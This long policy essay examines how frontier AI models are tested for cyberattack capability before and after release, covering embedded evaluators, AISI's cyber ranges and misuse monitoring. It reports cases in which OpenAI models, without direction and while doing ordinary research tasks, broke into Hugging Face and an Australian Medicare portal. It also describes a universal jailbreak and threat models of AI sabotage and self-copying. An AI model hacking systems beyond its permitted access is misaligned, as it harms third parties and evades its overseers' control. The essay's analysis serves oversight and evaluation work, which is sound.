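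### METR's argument that release is too late

In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued against relying on tests at release. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* starts by comparing AI models with ordinary products. Crash tests and toy inspections happen before sale because the main danger is to the customer, and that danger begins only when somebody buys the product. A powerful AI model is different because possessing it, or using it inside the company, can put outsiders at risk.

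METR gives three ways this could happen. A thief could copy the weights and use the model without the company's safeguards. Employees could misuse it in secret. The model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers, possibly while still in training. A test just before release comes after all of these risks have begun. METR therefore wants developers to forecast the abilities of future models and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. It also calls for better security, monitoring of internal use and public disclosure of how companies make these decisions.

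METR concedes that testing before release prevents many harms and is probably necessary, but argues that it is not enough and that other measures receive too little attention. Earlier testing alone does not prevent theft, for example. If a company trains a dangerous model and stores it on poorly protected computers, it can learn from an early evaluation how valuable the model is to a thief, but it needs better security to keep the thief out. METR also notes that a company can withdraw a released model from sale, but the trained weights remain worth stealing.

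In early 2025 much of this was a prediction, and it was unclear whether harm before release was likely enough to justify moving effort away from the release itself. Events in July 2026 strengthened METR's side. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing and without human direction. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation company Apollo Research, responded that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". The incident also complicates the argument for early testing, because the evaluation itself created the danger.

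OpenAI's treatment of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is a better test of whether a developer will act on its own early results. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in its safety framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company formally placed the model at that level on 1 September and began giving selected organisations access two days later, but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

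This sequence supports early testing in two ways. OpenAI changed how its own staff could use the model almost four weeks before the release, which it could not have done if it had tested only at release. It also acted while the evidence was still uncertain, as a developer should if evaluations tend to understate ability.

The Astra case is weaker support for leaving the decision to the developer. Employees were already working with the model when OpenAI announced the stricter controls, so the evaluation did not come before internal use in the way METR recommends. OpenAI itself decided that Astra had reached the company's most serious threshold, and then that the safeguards were good enough to release it anyway. Both judgements may have been right, but outsiders had to take them largely on trust, and OpenAI had a strong commercial interest in the second.

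### Placing outside evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation is meant to keep the benefits of early testing while reducing that self-interest. Outsiders work inside the developer with access like an employee's, so they can watch training, read internal results and question staff, which normal external testers cannot do. Testers told Axios that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to examine a model before release. They often had to share a single connection with strict usage limits, which ruled out large evaluations. In defence, the nearest equivalent is bringing operational testers into a programme early.

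Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon did the same. According to Reuters, Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Later that month both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

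The negotiations that followed were mostly about control. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. They also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Details of how a company trains a model can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging the model's risks.

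Anthropic's first choice of evaluator also raised doubts about independence. The company named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and agreed to pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, and that some evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

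Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, was much stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR staff with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators start with weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs approval before it publishes.

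OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The scheme's protocols cover conflicts of interest, dispute resolution and cooling-off periods. Apollo writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, during training, evaluation and internal use. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may use what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

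Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The criticism about employees is the most serious, because outsiders can often find a problem most quickly by talking to staff who know about it.

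An earlier dispute makes that kind of conversation harder. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak, which would limit what evaluators can learn from them.

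Embedded evaluators also risk gradually losing their independence. They depend on the company for access, may hope for another contract and work every day beside the people whose tests they are judging. Short staffing adds to the problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The Pentagon's operational test office was also short of staff in the 1980s. The right to publish limitations and contest redactions is a partial remedy. A stronger one would be to have someone other than the developer fund and appoint the evaluators, but neither company had arranged this by the end of November.

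The schemes have so far done little for cyber evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's four assessors will study alignment (whether models do what their developers intend), monitoring and the inner workings of models during training. None is assigned to measure offensive cyber capability or check a decision like the one about Astra. METR's broader access at Anthropic could extend to cyber tests, and Faculty's planned work there includes model evaluations and adversarial testing.

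## The case for an independent, realistic test before release

The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Department of Commerce, already do the cyber testing that OpenAI's embedded assessors will not do. They give new models hacking tasks, often before the public can use the models. This is the closest thing in AI to an operational test, and there is a good case for making it a fixed step before release.

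Much of the case for independent testing is that an outside tester can compare models from different companies. A company can test its own unreleased model but not a rival's, so it cannot tell whether a worrying result is specific to its model or common across the industry. In spring 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, and both completed it. AISI also had no product to sell, and it chose the tasks and counted the successes itself.

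The test should be realistic because the best models can now solve nearly all the short tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest single challenges on every attempt. AISI estimates that each would take an expert at least eight hours. Evaluators cannot rank the leading models with a test that they always pass. A model may also have every skill a real intrusion requires and still fail to carry out an attack that takes dozens of steps.

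A test just before release is the last chance for a bad result to keep a model from a very large number of people outside the company. If the developer publishes the weights, the release can't be reversed, because nobody can recall the copies. METR is right, though, that a test at this stage does nothing about theft or accidents that have already happened inside the company.

### Who does the testing, and on what terms

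AISI works with companies by agreement, and describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 began a partnership with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

The American agreements are similar. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced three more and outlined the terms. CAISI may test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and staff from other agencies may take part. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Any improvements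 they make afterwards are voluntary. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The other outside testers are private firms, such as Irregular. The system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document OpenAI released with the model in April 2026, reports tests by Irregular and two government bodies, AISI and CAISI. AISI and CAISI each received a version representative of the one OpenAI planned to launch and a second version trained to refuse less.

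The three testers used different methods. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on single challenges and a simulated network. CAISI combined challenges with probing by human experts, who saw only a marginal gain over an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of Irregular's 11 long scenarios at least once, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4, and that each success cost 2.7 times less. A government that had heard only from CAISI's experts would have thought GPT-5.5 a small improvement, while Irregular's results suggested a larger one.

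Testers usually have little time. SecureBio, which examined GPT-5.5 for biological risks, had from 2 to 9 April to study two pre-release checkpoints. OpenAI says these differed slightly from the model it released, so SecureBio planned to repeat its work on the final version.

### "The Last Ones"

AISI's most realistic cyber test is a range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network with four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines. The evaluators give the model a foothold inside the network and direct it to attack. The model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt ends when the model succeeds or has used 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

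No model had finished the range before Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

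A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that a later version of an existing model can change the estimate as much as a new release can.

OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts at "The Last Ones", while AISI's May post reports 3 of 10. A different checkpoint, a fresh set of runs or chance could explain the difference.

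In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after its launch but before the company published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that on a separate test of writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none.

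| Model | Reported | Attempts that finished "The Last Ones" | True success rates that fit this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | up to 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's card | April 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, in AISI's post | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
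| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

### What ten attempts can establish

The ranges in the last column of the table are wide because ten attempts are few. Suppose a model has the same chance of finishing on every attempt, and no attempt affects another. If that chance were only 7%, the model would still finish three or more times in about one in forty sets of ten attempts. If it were 65%, the model would finish three or fewer times about as rarely. The range from 7% to 65% is the 95% confidence interval, and any rate within it is reasonably consistent with 3 successes in 10.

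It is also easy to read too much into a run of failures. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%. This bound is one-sided because zero successes can only understate the true rate. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the range, but a model that finishes one attempt in four on average would also fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

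Comparisons between models are weaker still. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 would occur by chance more than a third of the time. AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, since it also finished "Cooling Tower". Estimating a success rate near 30% to within ten percentage points would take about 80 attempts, or up to 8 billion tokens for one model on one range. Average steps completed gives more information per attempt, because an attempt that fails at step 25 still counts for more than one that fails at step 5.

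The precision a tester needs depends on the decision. An attacker can try again, and on a network with no alarms a failed attempt uses up only tokens. A model with a true success rate of 7% has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On AISI's expert-level single challenges, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time with one attempt and 90.5% with five. One complete takeover is therefore good evidence that a model needs strong safeguards, but three takeovers against six is not good evidence for ranking two models.

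All these intervals also reflect only chance variation between attempts on a single network. Eighty more attempts on "The Last Ones" would provide almost no evidence of how a model performs on a network that somebody else built.

### What the range leaves out

AISI itself lists the main omissions from its ranges. Nobody defends the network, the usual defensive software is missing, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access that a real intruder would have to gain. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them, but that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. In a July post on open-weight models, AISI still described its ranges as lacking defenders, defensive tools and alert penalties.

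The missing defenders matter a good deal because the models seem to be worst at evading detection. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 98% of attempts at attacking simulated networks but only 54% of attempts at evading detection. Irregular also thought that poor operational security would limit the model in real attacks. The results from "The Last Ones" therefore probably overstate what the same models could do to a company that monitors its network.

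Testers can add some resistance to a range. One scenario in OpenAI's own range temporarily locks the model out if it trips too many defences at once, and GPT-5.5 passed this scenario, which two predecessors had failed. AISI has said it will build hardened ranges with active monitoring and staff who respond to an attack as it unfolds. Live internet access would also make a range more realistic, but it would put outsiders at some risk.

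The test also understates ability in one respect. Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached the token limit, and a well-funded attacker could afford more tokens.

### Scored as an operational test

The table below applies the defence criteria to AISI's range tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In defence testing, the threat is whatever opposes the system in the field. For a model carrying out a cyberattack, the equivalent is the people and software defending the target.

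| Criterion | What AISI's tests had | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A government body that designs and scores the tests, with access that companies can refuse | Mostly |
| Test article | Pre-release versions, including a launch-representative checkpoint and one with fewer refusals for GPT-5.5 | Partly |
| Typical users | AISI's own evaluators, with no novices or criminals | No |
| Threat | No defenders and no alarms | No |
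| Environment | About 20 machines with common weaknesses, and access already gained | Partly |
| Power to stop a release | None; the developer decides | No |

The test article scores only "partly" because of timing. AISI had a representative checkpoint of GPT-5.5, which is close to the defence standard. With Mythos Preview, a stronger checkpoint arrived within about a month and completed twice as many attempts. A test covers only one version of a product that changes this fast, so an outside tester would need the right to test again, just as the military repeats operational tests when a system changes.

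On "The Last Ones", the lack of typical users is less serious than it would be in a defence test, where the operator's skill can decide whether a system works. The model does nearly everything itself, and the operator only sets a goal, supplies access and pays for tokens. Typical users will matter more in human uplift studies, where a beginner may not know what to ask for.

The lack of defenders is the most damaging gap, and AISI could close it without anyone's permission, though it has no control over its lack of power over the release. With defenders added, "The Last Ones" would be a fair operational test of whether a model can take over a small company's network by itself. It would still not cover phishing, writing malware or finding new flaws in widely used software.

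### Safeguards off and safeguards on

Testing a model with its safeguards off measures what it could do for people who steal it or are skilled enough to bypass those safeguards, while testing with them on measures what it could do for ordinary customers. A company may need both tests before a launch, as the tests of GPT-5.5 show.

Reduced refusals allowed AISI to study what the model could do. AISI then tested the safeguards separately and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to give forbidden help with every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The method took experts six hours to develop and also worked over several turns while the model was using tools. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error.

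Safeguards that can be broken with six hours of expert work may well stop a casual criminal, but they offer little protection against an intelligence service. The score with safeguards off was therefore more relevant for capable attackers, at least for the version AISI broke. For less capable attackers, the relevant score was the final product's, which AISI never confirmed. OpenAI reports, however, that the final configuration blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks found in separate outside red-teaming.

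The joint test of Kimi K3 raises a different problem. The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models, which makes the comparison of underlying ability fair. But customers of the American companies always use those models with the filters on, while anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it without any outside filter. Using the scores to rank present danger would therefore exaggerate the danger from the American models, unless someone steals or jailbreaks them.

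### Four ways of being independent

An evaluator can be independent in different senses, most obviously by belonging to a separate organisation. AISI is part of the British government, and no AI company appoints its staff. But an evaluator that is separate from developers may still be subject to political influence. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported, in a story published by El Comercio as *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, that officials had asked CAISSI to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the government might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry.

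Either the government or the developer can pay for independent testing. Reflection hired Irregular to test its Beam model, while CAISSI runs on about $10 million a year of public money. That is roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and CAISSI has lost staff. Realistic cyber tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark, built on serious flaws that nobody had published. He said he would have to buy them on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

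An evaluator with its own staff and budget may still need the developer's permission to start testing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies lend their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to short testing windows and limited connections. Evaluators do not need the developer's permission to test models with published weights. Anyone may download GLM-5.2, so when CAISI (2026) assessed it, no developer could set a deadline or limit the number of requests.

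Finally, an evaluator may or may not control how its findings are published. AISI published its own account of GPT-5.5, so outsiders can see that its count of successes differs from the one in OpenAI's card. Irregular's findings on the same model appear as a summary in OpenAI's card.

An evaluator can be strong on one of these counts and weak on another. CAISSI has public funding and no commercial tie to the companies, but it depends on them for early access and has published very little lately. METR, working inside Anthropic, has deep access and a protected right to publish, but it works at the company's invitation.

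### Short access, secrecy and missing authority

The most practical objection is that outside testers get too little time to test well. A week is enough to run automated challenges and perhaps a cyber range, but AISI's plan allows several weeks for full red teaming. If testers only have time for quick work, a pre-release test may reassure the public more than it should.

The objection can be partly answered because the time is negotiable. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed US agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Outsiders can also build their ranges and practise on older checkpoints in advance, then save the last weeks for the final version. AISI's May results show that retesting is possible too. None of this helps if a company prefers to keep its launch date, so the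 objection describes current practice accurately, but it is not a reason against testing.

Secrecy is a more serious complaint, at least in the United States. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early August that the White House had completed the framework. The White House had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI published assessments of Chinese models in July, but in August members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a government agency crash-tests vehicles and shares the data with the public.

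Testers have good reasons to keep some things secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI, who says that models learn widely distributed tests, so governments need tests that no model has seen. Threat information may also be classified. These reasons justify withholding the tasks but not the results. AISI's posts describe the size of a range, the number of attempts, the token limit and the known gaps without showing how to carry out the attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith". Relying on unpublished government tests would require the same kind of faith in the government instead of the company.

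No agency in either country's scheme has the authority to hold back a model because it did badly. GPT-5.5 came out although AISI had not been able to check its final safeguards, and the American order states that the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (November 2026) describes a bill that would change this in the United States, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to the most powerful models before their first release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying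 out the agency's recommendations.

The bill is in some ways stronger than the defence law it resembles. 10 U.S.C. 4171 requires only that testers finish the operational test. A poor result does not by itself stop a weapon programme; officials read the findings and decide whether to proceed. A similar rule for AI could require only that an outside body finish its test on the final model and report before launch, leaving the decision with the developer. This would have delayed GPT-5.5 until AISI had a working copy of the safeguards, which seems a minor drawback. It would also avoid giving evaluators a veto based on ten attempts at one range.

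Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The government may also lack the capacity. His bill allows a developer to release its model if the review misses the deadline, so an understaffed agency could lose its say in the release.

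## The case for treating real use as the test

An outside tester can add defenders to a cyber range and insist on testing the final version of a model, but still has to invent the users and the targets. Real attackers choose their own targets, write their own prompts, and sometimes face security staff who don't expect an attack. Some people argue that only these conditions are operational, and that even a very good test before release is a late developmental test. On this view, the operational test begins at release, and its results come from post-deployment monitoring.

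### What only real use supplies

The argument for real use is strongest on the conditions that the range tests lacked. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had no typical users or defenders, while real use involves both. Customers also use the released version with its final safeguards. AISI did not manage to check GPT-5.5's final safeguards, but anyone who tried to get round them after the launch was testing them.

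Real use also happens on a scale that no evaluator can match. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of every 100,000. An evaluator who ran a thousand sessions would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. On a service with millions of users, it would happen every day.

Evaluators also look only for the harms they have thought of, but a model may do harm during work that nobody regarded as a cyber risk. The most discussed case of 2026, for example, began with a question about the cost of skin medicines.

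Critics can object that a test beginning on release day comes too late, because operational testing is supposed to inform the decision to field a system. Supporters can answer that hosted software differs from a tank because the developer runs the model on its own computers and can tighten the safeguards for every customer at once, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can also release the model to a few people at a time. Neither answer works for a model whose weights are public.

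### How developers look for cyber misuse

Monitoring usually begins with classifiers, which can block a suspicious request immediately or flag it for review. Because serious misuse is rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. If 100 of a million sessions were malicious, a classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 90 malicious sessions and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

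Cyber misuse is particularly hard to identify because security professionals and criminals make many of the same requests. A strict classifier can drive the professionals away. According to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*, guardrails on commercial models prompted analysts to switch to a Chinese model after the July intrusion.

Human investigators examine the accounts that trigger alarms. They read an account's history and look for others that share its payment details, network addresses or habits. One request to scan a network means little, but a week of scanning, password theft and ransom notes is easy to interpret. The company can then ban the accounts, though the people behind them may open new ones, and warn the intended victims, other AI companies or the police.

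Companies also publish threat reports, such as Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign in 2025. These reports are useful to defenders because they describe methods that attackers have used. They are poor evidence of how common misuse is, because companies choose which cases to publish.

Some misuse becomes known only because a victim or partner reports it. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had carried it out.

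The number of accounts a company has banned is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It goes up when misuse grows, but also when the classifiers improve or the rules become stricter. A better measure would compare the cases that different sources found, as ecologists do when they estimate an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose classifiers find 40 attackers and victims' reports identify 20, with 10 on both lists. The classifiers caught half of the attackers that victims reported, so they probably caught about half of all attackers, which would make the total about 80. The two sources together found 50, so they missed about 30. This estimate assumes that the sources work independently. If both tend to catch the clumsiest attackers, the true number is higher. A company could publish this calculation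 without revealing how its classifiers work.

### Release in stages

A staged release can make real use more like a designed experiment. The company gives access to a small group of users whose identities it knows, records what they do and agrees with them on how to report problems. For the release to work as a test, the company must also decide in advance what would count as failure, such as one confirmed intrusion or a certain number of successful jailbreaks. It admits more people only if the results stay within those limits, and it can remove access if they do not.

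Several companies restricted access to models with strong cyber abilities in 2026. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to critical industry partners, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*. The Australian government had access by early June, according to *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), independent MP Kate Chaney's summary of a news article. In September OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations first and limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

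The first users admitted to a restricted release are usually poorly suited to testing for misuse. A company that protects a power grid will learn how well the model detects flaws and how often the safeguards block legitimate work, but it is unlikely to try a ransomware attack. If the first stage passes without incident, the developer has learned little about what criminals will do in the next stage. It could learn more by having red teams act as criminals during the restricted stage, with the same access as other users.

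Restricting access also gives defenders time to repair their systems, but a rival company can cut that time short by selling a similar model to everyone, because attackers will use that one instead. AISI's results for GPT-5.5 suggested that abilities like those of Mythos Preview were already appearing in other leading models.

Moonshot AI planned to release Kimi K3 in two stages, first offering the model on its own service from 16 July and then publishing the weights by 27 July. In those eleven days, UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selective set of tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Eleven days is short for a field test, and Moonshot would not be able to recall the weights once it had published them.

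### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. This may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. OpenAI had asked the model how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and found a way into the non-public part of a website. While still looking for the answer, it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

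No customer was using this model, an experimental version that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards on the public products. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the activity as "internal training and evaluation". TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) calls it an internal capability evaluation, but OpenAI also said that such tasks train a model to find and analyse public information. It is unclear from these accounts whether this run was training or testing, but in either case the task was ordinary research and was not meant to measure hacking.

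The case therefore provides good evidence about delay but little about misuse by customers. The dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from emails tabled in parliament, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
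| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI's monitoring missed the breach for 54 days, even though OpenAI was running its own model on its own computers and had the records, which should have made the breach easier to detect. It found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began only because its models had already caused the Hugging Face incident.

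OpenAI already knew, so better detection would not have shortened the 29 days that followed. The company then sent its warning to the agency's mailbox for tips from the public, where the email sat for almost 36 hours.

Services Australia had not detected the intrusion either, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why. Using real targets makes a test realistic, but it produces evidence only if someone is monitoring them.

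Early accounts of the breach were also incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but on 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described OpenAI's activity on three other government websites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Days later, OpenAI said its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health system, and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at a national statistics agency.

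Detection can be much faster. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI began a cyber evaluation on 25 July in which some models went beyond the test network. AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August. AISI had far fewer machines to watch than OpenAI does, so its speed is only a rough guide to what a large developer could manage.

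OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, and models there now work from stored copies of web pages. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff urgently. It has asked its embedded assessors to evaluate its monitoring systems, which could provide an outside check on that claim.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. He also said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

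The Medicare dates show what a reporting law would have to specify. A rule that gave a developer three days from discovery to report would have brought the warning forward by almost four weeks, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. Such a rule could even reward a company for not looking, unless the law also required monitoring. A rule that covered only released products would not have applied to this case. The law would also need to name an office to receive the reports, with someone on duty to read them.

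### Monitoring and repeated tests

In follow-on operational testing, testers decide how many trials to run and what counts as success, and they record every failure. They can then report that a system failed in, for example, 3 of 40 missions. A monitoring team sees only the attempts that somebody noticed and rarely knows how many there were in total. If it finds nothing, the model may be safe or the monitoring may be poor, so a developer cannot count that result as a pass.

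Monitoring is better at showing that an old test result is out of date. Defence rules already list changes that require a fielded system to be retested, and AI evaluators could adopt a similar list.

| Event | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new set of tools, such as web access or a code runner | The model may now carry out steps that it could only describe | The same cyber range, with the new tools |
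| A newer checkpoint | Further training may have added skills | The same range, with the same token limit |
| A large price cut, or a cheaper model of similar ability | An attacker can afford many more attempts | Success for a fixed amount of money |
| Weaker or removed safeguards, or wider access | More people can reach abilities that the company had restricted | The final safeguards, and uplift studies with the new kind of user |
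| A widely known jailbreak | The score with safeguards off now applies to ordinary customers | The repaired safeguards |
| A real attack that no test covered | The threat model has a gap | A new task based on that attack |

A cheaper model may be more useful to an attacker even if it is no more skilful than the one it replaces, because the attacker can afford more attempts. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full-length range attempt at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese models. One attempt with Opus therefore cost as much as 71 with V4-Pro. If a model at V4-Pro's price succeeded in only 5% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, 71 of them would produce at least one success about 97% of the time. V4-Pro got less far on the range than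 older Claude models, so its own success rate may be much lower. The defenders of a network would also notice repeated attempts.

The developer will usually see these events first, and only the developer can see some of them. An outside tester can read about a new price but may not know that the company has relaxed a classifier. A retesting scheme must therefore require the developer to tell the tester about such changes, and give the tester the right to run the test again. Token costs should seldom be an obstacle, since ten attempts with Opus would cost about $850 at AISI's figures.

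### Models that nobody can watch

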